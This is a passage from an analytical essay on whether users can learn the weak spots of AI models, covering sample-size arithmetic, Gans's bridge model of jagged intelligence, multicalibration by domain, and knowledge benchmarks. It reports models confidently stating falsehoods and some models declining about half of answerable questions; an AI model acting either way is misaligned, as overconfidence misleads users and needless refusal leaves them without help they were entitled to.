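In *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues tested which error boundaries users can learn. They distinguished the parsimony of an AI's errors, meaning how few features it takes to describe where the errors fall, from their stochasticity, meaning whether the AI errs every time inside that region or only sometimes. People worked better with an AI whose errors were parsimonious and not stochastic. For example, "always wrong about small red objects" is much easier to learn than "sometimes wrong about small red objects unless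 they are round."

By this standard, the weak spots of language models are close to a worst case. The green and blue sets had the simplest possible description, but the AI failed only a third of the time in each. The brand case in the consulting experiment also had a region that took close reading to recognise. Mineault and colleagues think people are dramatically wrong about how AI behaviour carries over from one task to another, because an AI lacks the mental processes that make a person's mistakes predictable. They see more progress in software that predicts when another AI will succeed, but a listener who needs such software is no longer learning the weak spots herself.

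### How many answers a user has to check

Even a user with no misconceptions would learn slowly, because a few answers carry little information. Suppose she knows that an AI is right 80% of the time in general and suspects that it does worse on tax questions, where the true figure is 65%. She wants a 5% risk of raising a false alarm if tax is no different, and an 80% chance of noticing the weakness if it is real. The number of tax answers she has to check is

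n = ((1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20) + 0.84 × √(0.65 × 0.35)) / (0.80 − 0.65))²,

which comes to about 63. At one checked answer per working day, this takes nearly 13 weeks. If she does not know the general figure and has to compare two domains with each other, she needs nearly 140 answers in each.

A user might reasonably settle for less evidence than these scientific standards require. Suppose she starts out thinking that the AI's accuracy on tax questions is equally likely to be 65% or 80%. Every wrong answer multiplies the odds of the lower figure by 0.35/0.20, or 1.75, and every right answer multiplies them by 0.65/0.80, or about 0.81. After 23 answers, eight of them wrong, the odds are about four to one that tax is a weak domain. She would get there in less than five weeks, though by chance she may see only four or five wrong answers in that time and conclude the opposite.

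Users can also miss errors when they check answers. The consultants' clients would have had trouble spotting them, since wrong recommendations written with AI read better than right ones written without it. If a user catches only half of the AI's errors, an accuracy of 65% will look like 82.5%, and 80% will look like 90%. This halves the difference she has to detect and raises the number of answers she needs from 63 to about 147. Checking that many would take her more than six months for a single domain, by which time the developer may have replaced the model.

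A severe weak spot is easier to recognise than a mild one once a user encounters it. In the earlier contract example, a single wrong answer about the troublesome clause would be strong evidence, because wrong answers are 60 times as likely there as elsewhere. But only one question in fifty concerned that clause, so a user who asks one question per working day would ask about it roughly once every ten weeks. She also has to realise that the clause caused the error, rather than the wording of her question or the length of the document.

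### Gans's bridge

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans works out what a user should do if she can see an AI's average quality but not where it is good or bad. He treats the possible tasks as places along a line. At scattered points on the line the AI has the correct answer, and in the gaps it estimates from the nearest points on either side. The correct answer wanders at random from place to place, like a particle in Brownian motion, so the estimates get worse further from the points. In a gap of length X, the expected squared error at distance d from one end is

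d × (X − d) / X.

In a gap of length X, the error is zero at the ends and X/4 in the middle, and it averages X/6. Longer gaps therefore have higher error, and they also contain more of the tasks.

Gans illustrates this with a bridge. The points are pylons and the gaps are spans, which are safe if short and sag dangerously if long. Suppose spans of 2 and 8 metres alternate. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But a walker spends 20% of the way on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span under her feet is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If she will accept at most 6 metres, she would wrongly decide to cross if she relied on the engineer's figure. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. It also applies to buses, since most passengers ride on crowded ones and the average bus is emptier than theirs.

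Doubling the number of pylons cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The engineer's average falls to 2.5 metres and the walker's to 3.4, but the walker still spends 80% of the way on the longer spans. Gans models scaling, the use of more data and computing power to improve an AI system, in the same way. Scaling lowers the error everywhere but leaves the relative unevenness unchanged. He thinks this helps explain why surprising failures persist while benchmark scores improve.

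The unchanged 80% is the share of tasks that fall in the longer gaps, not the share of answers that are wrong. The walker who refused to cross at 6.8 metres would cross at 3.4, and every span is now within her limit. A user with a fixed standard could therefore see all the weak spots that matter to her disappear, even though the frontier was just as jagged as before in relative terms.

The result also depends on where the new pylons go. Doubling adds two pylons to every ten metres of bridge. If both go in the long span, they divide it into three spans of about 2.7 metres, and the walker's average drops to about 2.5 metres instead of 3.4. Gans shows that an extra point always helps most in the middle of the longest gap. A developer who looked for a model's worst gaps could therefore make it less jagged, and the 80% would fall. But on a benchmark that counts every gap equally, a new point earns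 as much credit in a short gap as in a long one, so the developer has little reason to look.

In the full model the points fall at random, and the average gap around a user's task is exactly twice the average gap overall. This assumes that users' tasks are spread evenly along the line, which may well be false. In the linguistics study described earlier, GPT-4o did better on subfields that were more visible online, and people probably ask more questions about topics that many others write about. If so, users' tasks fall near the points more often than Gans assumes, and users could even have a better experience than the engineer's average.

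### Seeing the gaps and learning where they are

Gans next compares two users. The blind user knows only the AI's average error and has to use the AI for every task or for none. The calibrated user knows the expected error for each task and can decide case by case. For both, using the AI on a task is worth 1 − (expected error)/q, and not using it is worth 0. Here q is the largest expected error at which the AI is still worth using, so it is low when mistakes are serious.

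On the original bridge, the average error is 6.8/6, or about 1.13. If q is 1, the blind user loses about 0.13 per task by relying on the AI, so should not use it. The calibrated user relies on it throughout the short spans, where the error never exceeds 0.5, and within about 1.2 metres of the pylons on the long spans. She uses it for 43% of her tasks and gains about 0.24 per task, averaged over all of them. Gans proves that in his model the calibrated user always gains something, however poor the AI is on average.

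The advantage of seeing the gaps shrinks as the AI improves. With randomly placed points, the advantage is about 0.34 per task when a user who can't see the gaps is indifferent about using the AI. At four times the density of points, it would be only about 0.002, because almost every task would be safe. Raising the stakes fourfold would restore the whole advantage, since the result depends only on the density multiplied by q. Discounting an AI by domain is therefore most useful for a middling system, or for a good one used where mistakes are serious.

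Many AI products offer a slower "reasoning" mode that costs more. Gans models it as an additional, imperfect source of evidence about the answer, which helps most where the error is largest. The calibrated user pays for it only on difficult tasks, and still doesn't use the AI on the worst ones if reasoning is too unreliable to make the answers useful. The blind user must pay for it on every task or none. Reasoning therefore reduces the harm from weak spots, but users still need to know where those are to get the full benefit.

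Nobody has a perfect view of local error, and Gans uses it as a benchmark. To describe how a user could approach it by experience, he assumes that she checks answers, that each check is a noisy measurement of the error at that place, and that she expects similar tasks to be similarly reliable. She always tests the AI next where she is least sure of it. Gans proves that after t checks

m ≤ 4 × s² × γ / (t − t₀).

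Here m is her remaining uncertainty about the place she knows least, s² is the noise in one check, and γ is the most she could learn about the whole map from t checks. t₀ is the number of early checks she needs to bring m down to s².

How quickly this limit falls depends on γ, which depends on how many independent ways tasks can differ, such as subject, length, format and wording. For one standard type of rough map, ignoring smaller factors, halving the limit takes four times as many checks if tasks differ in one way, eight times as many if they differ in two, and 2,048 times as many if they differ in ten. A clerk who uses an AI to fill in the same form every day could therefore learn its weaknesses fairly soon, while someone who asks it about everything might never learn them.

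Gans calls this a speed limit on mastery, but the name is misleading because the inequality guarantees a minimum speed. It limits how unsure a diligent learner can remain, and does not rule out learning faster. The case for slow learning is that the guarantee becomes very weak when tasks vary in many ways, and that real users are less diligent than Gans's learner. That learner deliberately tests the AI where it may be dangerous, which a doctor or lawyer can seldom do with real cases, and the AI does not change while she learns.

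A more cautious user checks answers only on tasks she already trusts the AI with. If what she learns carries over only to fairly similar tasks, she never finds out about improvements on very different ones. Gans calls this an abstention trap. Someone whose chatbot kept getting the length of her 50-word poems wrong in 2023 may have stopped asking, and would not know if a newer model got it right. Gans assumes that a new version is never worse at anything, so outdated beliefs can only make the user miss opportunities. This assumption is too generous, because Claude 5 Sonnet gave unqualified wrong answers more often than its predecessor in the test by Şenol and colleagues. A user can therefore also go on trusting an AI on tasks where it has become worse.

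Gans's basic model does not include fields. The gaps fall at random, so no stretch of the line is better than another on average, and a label such as "law" would not help a user predict where the AI is weak. This makes learning harder than it would be under premise 2. Gans mentions, as an extension, that the density of points could vary from place to place. If it varied by field, a user could learn one number per field, though she would miss the weak spots within each field. With ten fields and 63 checked answers in each, she would need 630 answers, or about two and a half years at one per working day. A hundred colleagues who each checked one answer a day and pooled their results would need seven days.

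## What calibration by domain would require

A hundred colleagues who pool their checks of an AI's answers can learn in a week what would take one of them years. A testing company or a developer could grade thousands of answers once and publish the results for everybody. Premise 3 allows listeners to learn an AI's weak areas from published measurements as well as from use.

A published reliability map would list how often the system is right on each kind of question, and a user would look up her subject. Alternatively, the system could state its confidence in each answer, such as "78%", so that she wouldn't have to look anything up. But this protects her only if the stated confidence matches how often the system is right on questions like hers.

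### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right at every level of confidence, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, point out that a single answer is simply right or wrong, so it may make no sense to speak of its probability in isolation. A figure like 80% describes a group of answers, and it can change depending on which group is chosen.

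Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, regardless of how much confidence the system assigns to them. A model that is right 95% of the time but always assigns 70% confidence is accurate but badly calibrated. A model can also be perfectly calibrated but not very useful, for example if it is right 30% of the time and always assigns 30% confidence.

A system may also be good or bad at ranking its answers, which means giving right ones more confidence than wrong ones. Researchers usually measure this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A model that reports 99% confidence whenever it is right and 98% whenever it is wrong ranks perfectly, but a user who trusts those figures will accept every mistake. A model that reports 78% confidence in every answer,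 and is right 78% of the time, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user tell right answers from wrong ones.

Whether an AI's confidence scores must be accurate or only correctly ordered depends on what the user wants to do. An editor with time to check a tenth of the AI's answers needs only the correct order, because she will start with the least confident ones. Someone deciding whether an answer is safe enough to act on needs the score itself to be accurate.

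The Brier score combines the two. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. Detommaso and colleagues show that it equals the squared calibration error plus the variation in results that the confidence leaves unexplained. The model that always gives 78% confidence has no calibration error, but its Brier score is 0.78 × 0.22, or about 0.172, because a constant confidence explains none of that variation. A model can therefore have a better Brier score than another and still be worse calibrated.

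### How a good average hides a bad field

Suppose the model that always says 78% answers 1,000 questions, some about medicine and the rest about tax law.

| Field | Answers | Stated confidence | Right | Error in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 600 | 78% | 540 (90%) | 12 points too low |
| Tax law | 400 | 78% | 240 (60%) | 18 points too high |
| Both | 1,000 | 78% | 780 (78%) | none |

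The errors cancel, since 600 × 12 equals 400 × 18. A test that pooled the two fields would show perfect calibration. But a user who relies on any answer with at least 75% confidence would accept every tax answer, and 40% of them would be wrong. She would be safer with no confidence figure, because then she might check the answers.

Detommaso and colleagues give a similar example that combines questions about the capitals of American states with requests for academic citations in functional analysis, a branch of mathematics. A model could be far too confident in its citations and not confident enough about the capitals, yet still be calibrated in the ordinary sense.

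There is evidence that this pattern occurs. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models were most overconfident on difficult tests and substantially underconfident on easy ones. If a model's confidence varies less than the difficulty of the questions, it will tend to be overconfident in the fields where it does badly, like tax law in the example, and those are the fields where a user most needs a warning.

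### Calibration in many groups at once

The obvious remedy is to require calibration in each field separately. Computer scientists have a stronger version, multicalibration, which requires it in many groups at once, even when the groups overlap. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced it to prevent discrimination. In its example, a lender predicts who will repay a mortgage. If people in one community repay less often on average, the lender could assign every member that average. Its predictions would be calibrated for the community as a whole but unfair to the members who are well able to repay.

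For an AI system, multicalibration requires that

P(right | confidence = p and the question is in group g) = p

for every confidence level p and every group g on a chosen list, up to some tolerance. The list could include "medicine", "questions that need a calculation" and "questions in French", and one question could be in all three.

The list cannot include every possible group. If every question were its own group, a system would have to know in advance whether each of its answers was right. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore ask only for groups that are large enough and that someone could identify from the information available beforehand. In their example, a forecaster gives each of ten days an 80% chance of rain in one city and a 20% chance in another. It rains on eight days in the first city and on two in the second. The first city's mayor complains that her sunny days were given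 an 80% chance of rain, while the other city's sunny days were given only 20%. She is right, but nobody could have told in advance which days would be sunny. The questions an AI gets wrong are like the sunny days, because they too form a group that can be identified only afterwards. Discounting has the same limit, since a listener must be able to see the boundary before she hears the answer.

The usual way to achieve multicalibration is to leave the AI unchanged and correct its stated confidence afterwards. Using graded answers, the procedure finds the combination of group and confidence level that adds most to the Brier score, replaces the stated confidence there with the actual share of right answers, and repeats. In the example, tax law adds 0.4 × 0.18², or about 0.013, and medicine adds 0.6 × 0.12², or about 0.009. The procedure therefore lowers the confidence on tax answers from 78%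 to 60% first, then raises it on medical answers from 78% to 90%. Where groups overlap, correcting one can undo the correction of another, so the procedure continues until no group's error exceeds a set limit.

Without changing any answers, these two corrections lower the Brier score from 0.172 to 0.150 and raise the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one from 0.5 to about 0.71. In this example, the user mainly needed to know which field a question belonged to.

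A real model's confidence can match its accuracy across a topic overall but not within parts of it. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, corrected the confidence scores for answers by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, topic by topic. For computer security answers with corrected confidence between 70% and 80%, average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%. But among these answers, only 50.0% were right when the model's written reasoning had included several plausible options, compared with 90.6% of the others. The groups are small (the larger has 53 answers), but the gap is too wide to be chance. The presence of several plausible options in the reasoning is a visible sign of this weak spot, and it has nothing to do with the subject.

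Fedorova and colleagues then compared corrections based on topic with those based on features of the reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim. The table gives Brier scores on four tests of knowledge.

| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| One for all answers together | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
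| By topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| By features of the reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| By both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Correcting the general overconfidence produced most of the improvement. Correcting by topic removed a further 7% to 23% of the remaining score, so knowing the topic helps. On three of the four tests, though, features of the reasoning helped more, and once the correction used them, adding topics made almost no difference. Correcting by reasoning alone also improved calibration within topics. Fedorova and colleagues take this to suggest that errors in the confidence scores depend on how the model reasoned rather than on what the user asked about.

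If this holds for larger models, the field of a question is a useful clue to a model's reliability, but not the best one. A listener who sees only the question still has to rely on the field, while a developer can also use the model's reasoning and give the listener a single corrected confidence figure.

### Choosing the domains and recognising them

Measuring an AI by domain requires choosing the domains, and two aims favor different choices. One aim is to cover domains where mistakes have serious consequences, such as medicine, whether or not the AI is unusual there. Fedorova and colleagues call these domains externally important. The other is to choose domains that separate good answers from bad ones.

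Artificial Analysis, a testing company, chose the six domains of its knowledge test because they account for 44% of American wages and people working in them increasingly use language models (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The domains are business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined domain of science, engineering and mathematics. These categories are sensible for customers, but choosing them this way doesn't ensure that an AI is equally competent throughout each one.

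Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, tested whether headings like these are natural units. The study sorted the subjects of MMLU into six groups and measured how well 33 models ranked their own answers in each subject. If the groups were natural units, how well a model did this in one subject would correlate more strongly with how well it did in the same group's other subjects than in subjects outside the group. The correlation was 0.173 both within and between groups, and Cacioli calls the groups pragmatic.

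A computer can look for better groups. Detommaso and colleagues clustered questions with similar wording and meaning, and they also had the language model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt. The clusters may fit the errors better, but they have no names that a user would know, so a patient can't learn to distrust an AI on one of them as she could on drug interactions. The product has to adjust the confidence figure for her, and she then relies on the product rather than on her own knowledge of where the AI is weak.

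Once the domains exist, a person or program has to assign each new question to one of them. Mistakes in this step are hard to notice in the averages. Suppose 40 of the 400 tax questions in the example are about deducting care-home fees, and a program files them under medicine. If the model gets 60% of these right too, the measured accuracy for medicine falls only from 90% to 88%, but for those 40 questions the user sees 88% when the true figure is 60%. Overlapping groups help, because a question about care-home fees can count as both medicine and tax. Fedorova and colleagues make the same point about a question on a medical regulation, which belongs to both medicine and law.

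### Grading enough answers

For a single domain, the number of graded answers needed to estimate an accuracy of p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d².

Estimating an accuracy of 80% to within 5 percentage points takes about 246 answers. An accuracy of 50% takes the most, about 385. At 246 answers per domain, 50 domains would take 12,300. If a qualified person needs five minutes to grade each answer, the grading would take about 1,000 hours, or half a working year. A large AI company could easily afford this.

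Testing calibration takes many more graded answers, because it has to be checked at each level of confidence. With 50 domains and ten confidence levels there are 500 cells, and at 385 answers per cell the test needs 192,500 answers. Grading them by hand would take about eight working years. A well-calibrated model would need fewer, roughly 129,000, because accuracies near 0% and 100% are easier to estimate, but the tester can't assume good calibration before testing for it.

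Filling the cells is harder still, because language models tend to state confidence near the top of the scale, which leaves some cells almost empty. If only 2% of a model's tax answers have a stated confidence between 50% and 60%, a tester would have to grade 19,250 tax answers to get 385 in that range. Detommaso and colleagues warn that corrections based on cells with few answers fit random noise in the sample, and they adapted the method to use larger cells.

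Overlapping groups somewhat reduce the number of graded answers needed, because each answer counts towards every group it belongs to. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' simplest bound on how many examples are enough grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. However, it also grows with the sixth power of how rare the smallest group is, so halving that group's share multiplies the bound by 64. They later improve this bound, but small domains still require many examples under any method.

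For high-stakes uses, a tester who wants to claim with 95% confidence that a system errs less than 1% of the time in some domain needs about 300 answers without a mistake. If one answer is wrong, the tester needs about 470 answers in total. A hospital that wants this assurance for each of 50 kinds of medication question needs about 15,000 answers, all of them correct.

By these figures, existing tests are large enough for broad fields but too small for narrow ones. AA-Omniscience began with 6,000 questions in 42 topics, an average of 1,000 per domain and 143 per topic. The worst-case margins of error are about 3 points for a domain and 8 points for a topic. Bringing every topic within 5 points would take 16,170 questions. Artificial Analysis made a tenth of the questions public, and Jackson and colleagues caution that this sample is too small for reliable results by domain or topic.

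It is harder to measure how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones in each subject, because good models make few mistakes to compare. Cacioli used 250 questions per group, and the median number of errors was 20. When he split the questions in half at random and computed each model's profile across the six groups from each half, the two profiles correlated at only about 0.16. He therefore released the individual profiles for exploration only and rests his conclusions on the average across 33 models. More accurate models need more questions, and one that is right 95% of the time would need 2,000 per group to produce 100 errors.

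Measuring calibration also requires deciding which answers are right. Jackson and colleagues automated nearly the whole process. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and a Google model marked the answers, chosen because it agreed with human graders better than the alternatives they tried. They acknowledge that GPT-5's wording might favour related models. They kept only questions with one short, exact answer so that marking could be automated. One question asks which Privy Council case decided in 2020 addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. This restriction excludes questions that clients are much more likely to ask, such as whether they have a claim worth pursuing.

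The graded questions need to resemble the ones people will ask. Fedorova and colleagues name this as the main limitation of the approach and note that a predictor built on answers to trivia questions may go wrong when the model discusses politics. Making questions easy to grade therefore conflicts with making them realistic, and a large test of short facts can precisely measure performance on a task users rarely need.

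### Discounting, abstaining and referring

A user who knows the figures for the example can treat a tax answer given with 78% confidence as 60% likely to be right. The system can also use the figures to choose which questions to answer. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and declining scores 0. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above k/(1 + k). If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the threshold is 75%. The uncorrected model's confidence is above the threshold on every question, so it answers them all and scores 780 − 3 × 220 = 120. With its confidence corrected by field, it answers only the medical questions and scores 540 − 3 × 60 = 360. If it also passes the tax questions to a specialist system that gets 85% of them right, that adds 340 − 3 × 60 = 160, for a total of 520.

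Most tests give developers no reason to build such a model, because they reward guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and three colleagues argue that training towards such tests reinforces overconfidence, so models continue to hallucinate, meaning that they confidently state falsehoods. Jackson and colleagues accept this explanation and built AA-Omniscience in response. It deducts a point for a wrong answer, so guessing raises a model's expected score only when the guess is more than 50% likely to be right. The instructions given to models state that saying they don't know is better than answering wrongly.

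The change has begun to reach more general rankings. According to the machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka, version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis's overall index gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on the knowledge test and 5% to avoiding wrong answers when the model can't give the right one. Although accuracy counts for more, the index discourages guessing more than these weights suggest. If the two parts simply add up, a model that gets half the questions right and a quarter wrong would raise its expected score by guessing on a question it would otherwise skip only if the guess is about 67% likely to be right.

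A test that rewards caution can reward too much of it. Jackson and colleagues admit that a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth of 36 at the test's launch. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results from September 2026, the very small model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, though it was very unlikely to have been the most knowledgeable.

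*KGHaluBench* (2026), another test of factual knowledge, shows the benefits and drawbacks of declining to answer. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each answered 38.8% of its questions correctly, but Llama gave wrong answers to 30% and Gemma to 59%, because Llama declined far more often. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half of all questions, which the researchers say severely limits their usefulness. They suggest that a model that declines should tell the user where to find reliable information, and this is the easiest kind of referral to provide.

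### What current models do

Earlier in 2026, the most accurate models usually gave a wrong answer when they lacked the right one, but that is no longer true of every leading model. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision that dropped questions most models could by then answer easily, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so Fable must have answered about 22% wrongly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and gave wrong answers in only 11% of the cases where it wasn't right. These figures imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong, and declined or partly answered the rest.

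Fable is more useful if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good, and Carbon is more useful if it does more harm than that. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had a hallucination rate of only 4%, so models that know a great deal can also abstain at this level.

The published results by domain are less helpful to a listener than they look. Artificial Analysis displays them as a chart that colours the best score in each domain green and the worst red. The colours compare models within a domain, which helps a law firm choose which model to buy. Someone who already uses a model can't learn from them whether to trust it less on law than on business, because a green square in law may stand for a lower score than a yellow one in business.

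In Jackson and colleagues' first results, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Grok 4 Fast came seventh in science but sixteenth overall.

Studies of models' confidence disagree about how much the subject matters. *I-CALM* (2026) found that on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, GPT-4o mini's confidence was about equally reliable in most subjects but noticeably worse in law and engineering. The model is old, and one model's weak subjects are poor evidence of another's.

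Across Cacioli's 33 models, confidence separated right from wrong answers best on applied and professional subjects, with an average AUROC of 0.750, and worst on formal reasoning (0.655) and natural science (0.662). The groups in between were too close to rank. Difficulty alone does not explain the order, because the applied subjects had the lowest accuracy of the six groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.889 on applied subjects but 0.485 on natural science, where its confidence was no better than chance at separating right from wrong answers. The gap is not visible in its overall score of 0.712. Cacioli did not prompt the models to reason before answering and stating their confidence, which may have handicapped them most in mathematics and science.

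*HalluHard* (2026), by contrast, tested models on both invented and very obscure things in the arts, geography, history, research papers and science, and concluded that hallucination did not seem to depend on the domain. The length of the answer mattered more, since models declined much more often when the question called for a short answer than when they wrote at length. Perhaps a model's tendency to invent answers is similar across subjects, while the quality of its confidence varies moderately. The studies used different models and questions, so this is only a guess.

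The philosopher Eric Schliesser, in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026), quotes an interview in which the mathematician and Fields Medalist Terence Tao complained that "AI tools do not rate their own confidence accurately". Tao said they usually either give no good indication of confidence or claim to be certain. He thinks it is fine to propose something tentatively as long as the uncertainty is flagged. Schliesser adds that an answer can be wrong even when its stated confidence is accurate. A calibrated system, for example, should be wrong on one in ten of the claims it makes with 90% confidence.

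*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) later tested a stronger model on the kind of problem Tao had in mind. The experiment asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that the model thought it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving, and to state its chance for each. An audit removed 13, and the model attempted the other 87. Its stated chances had an AUROC of 0.714, which means that in about 71% of pairs of one settled and one unsettled conjecture, the model had given the settled one the higher chance. That would help a mathematician decide which proofs to read first, but it doesn't show that the model settles about 80% of the conjectures to which it gives an 80% chance.

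Even when a model's internal estimate is good, the model can communicate it badly. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) tested how well models put the likelihood of an event into words. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96, but most others did much worse, and their scores varied with the subject of the example in no pattern that a user could learn. When the models had to convey how uncertain an estimate was, none scored above 0.40. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) asked models for ranges around rough numerical estimates, and the true value fell outside those ranges more often than the models' stated confidence implied. Training may be partly responsible. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports evidence that training on human feedback can damage calibration.

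All of these measurements describe particular models and must be repeated for each new release. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions. Larger models were generally better calibrated, but newer ones were not always, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Two models did better than the human tester, while several did worse than a baseline that guesses at random and correctly reports its odds of being right.

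Cacioli's comparison of successive models suggests why a small adjustment can't make an old measurement fit a new model. He looked at questions that the earlier model had answered wrongly with at least 70% confidence. Gemma 4 31B corrected 83% of its predecessor's confident mistakes, but was still very confident when wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected only 35% of Opus 4.1's, but its average confidence in the remaining mistakes fell from 89% to 81%. Both models improved at ranking their answers. Users of the new Gemma would see fewer errors, while users of the new Opus would get slightly better warnings.

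Testers don't always keep up with new models. When Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place on AA-Omniscience, The Decoder reported that no results by domain were available for it. The overall lead has also changed quickly. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led in April 2026 with a score of 33, according to Artificial Analysis, and GPT-6 Astra led in September with 44. A tester can reuse a private set of questions for many models, so the main repeated expense is grading, which computers can do for short factual answers. When open-ended answers need human graders, half a working year of grading per model is a modest expense for a developer but a large one for a university department.

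### Questions without an answer key

All of this assumes that someone can say which answers are right. In ethics and politics, people often disagree about that. A grader can't mark an answer about whether a country should allow assisted dying, so the share of right answers at 80% confidence has no agreed value. The discounting formula fails for the same reason, since r is how often the speaker is right.

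Some political questions do have answers that can be checked, though sometimes only later. Election forecasts can count towards calibration once the votes are in, and so can claims about how many people a policy affected. Many disputed questions combine factual issues with issues of value. Economists disagree about whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, but they could in principle settle it. Whether any job losses would be worth the higher wages depends on values. An AI could give a well-calibrated probability for the first question but not the second. It could then follow Ballantyne's advice to trespassers and make only a conditional claim, such as "if saving jobs matters more to you than raising the lowest wages, the evidence favours this policy."

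Testers can also create an answer key. MMLU has one for its moral questions, some of which ask which actions are clearly wrong by ordinary moral standards in the United States as of 2020. These are factual questions about American opinion, so a model can get them right or wrong. In Cacioli's "Social/Moral" group, one of six, the models he tested scored 0.697, close to the average. That score measures how well their confidence tracked the answer key, not the quality of their moral judgment.

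A panel of judges could decide which open-ended answers count as good. Detommaso and colleagues take no position on what makes an answer good, and their method works with any labels that human evaluators provide. In ethics, it would estimate the chance that a particular panel approves of an answer. Suppose 70% of one panel and 30% of another approve of what a chatbot says about assisted dying. A chatbot calibrated to the first panel would report 70% confidence, which is 40 points too high for the second. A developer would have to choose the panel and tell users whose approval the number predicts.

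The sensible response to a question about values may be to set out the disagreement rather than pick a side or refuse. Models are not good at noticing when to do this. *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (2025) describes an earlier test, AbstentionBench, in which models were least likely to abstain on subjective questions and on questions that left out necessary information. The paper's method has a model consider a question from several angles before deciding whether to answer, and it improved the handling of subjective questions by 5 to 12 percentage points.

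A confidence figure could do particular harm here. If a product marks medical answers green because the model did well on thousands of graded medical questions, a user may give the same weight to a green mark beside an answer about abortion, even though that mark may reflect only how sure the model sounds. This is trespassing in the strict sense, because the model's measured performance in one field lends authority to its answers in a field where nobody has measured it. But this boundary is easy to recognise, and a developer could respect it by showing no figure for such answers.

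## Whether the boundaries fade as capability broadens

Knowing where an AI system is weak is useful only while those weaknesses last. People extend their competence slowly, so others have time to notice. AI developers replace a model within months, usually with one that is better at most things. By the time listeners have learned that a system is weak in medicine, it may no longer be. Premise 4, that the boundaries last long enough to be worth learning, could therefore fail even if the other premises hold. Whether it does depends partly on what counts as a boundary.

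### Three standards for a boundary

An AI might fall below a fixed threshold of expertise, below the best available human, or below its own best performance. Ballantyne's definition of an expert uses a fixed threshold. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic analysis of firms that can employ both people and AI, gives a formal version of the best-human standard. It calls an AI "supercompetent" if, in every productive domain d,

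y_d(AI) > the largest y_d(person) among all people,

where y_d is competence in that domain. The condition compares the AI with people one domain at a time and never compares two domains, so a supercompetent AI can still be uneven.

Suppose a system is right 99.9% of the time in physics and 97% in medicine, where the best doctors reach 90%.

| Standard | Is medicine outside the boundary? | What a patient can conclude |
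|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | No, because 97% clears any threshold that the best doctors clear | The system is an expert on medicine |
| Best available human | No, because 97% beats 90% | If the system and her doctor disagree, the system is more likely to be right |
| Own best performance | Yes, because the system errs 30 times as often as in physics | She should trust it less than she would on physics |

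The fixed threshold doesn't help a patient whose doctor disagrees with the system, since both are experts. The best-human standard favours the system, but doesn't show by how much. If the question has a yes-or-no answer and the two err independently, they will disagree on about 12% of questions, and the system will be right in

0.97 × 0.10 / (0.97 × 0.10 + 0.03 × 0.90) = 78%

of those cases. The patient should lean towards the system, but a third opinion is worth having before a dangerous treatment. When the two agree, they are right 99.7% of the time, so a less accurate doctor is still a useful check. In physics, an objection from someone who is right 90% of the time would still leave the system 99% likely to be right.

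The own-best standard matters most for surprising claims. If a listener gives a claim a 5% chance and the system then asserts it, the discounting formula implies that she should raise her estimate to 98% if the claim is about physics, but only to 63% if it is about medicine. If she trusts the system as much in medicine as in physics, she will be almost certain of a medical claim that she should seriously doubt. Pauling's listeners made the same mistake, and she can make it even if the system is better at medicine than any doctor.

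A boundary of this kind hardly ever disappears, because the system would have to be equally reliable in everything. It can even grow without the system getting worse at anything. If the system stayed 97% reliable in medicine while its errors in physics fell to one in 10,000, it would err 300 times as often in medicine as in physics. Patients would be no worse off, because what matters to them is whether 97% is good enough for the decision they face.

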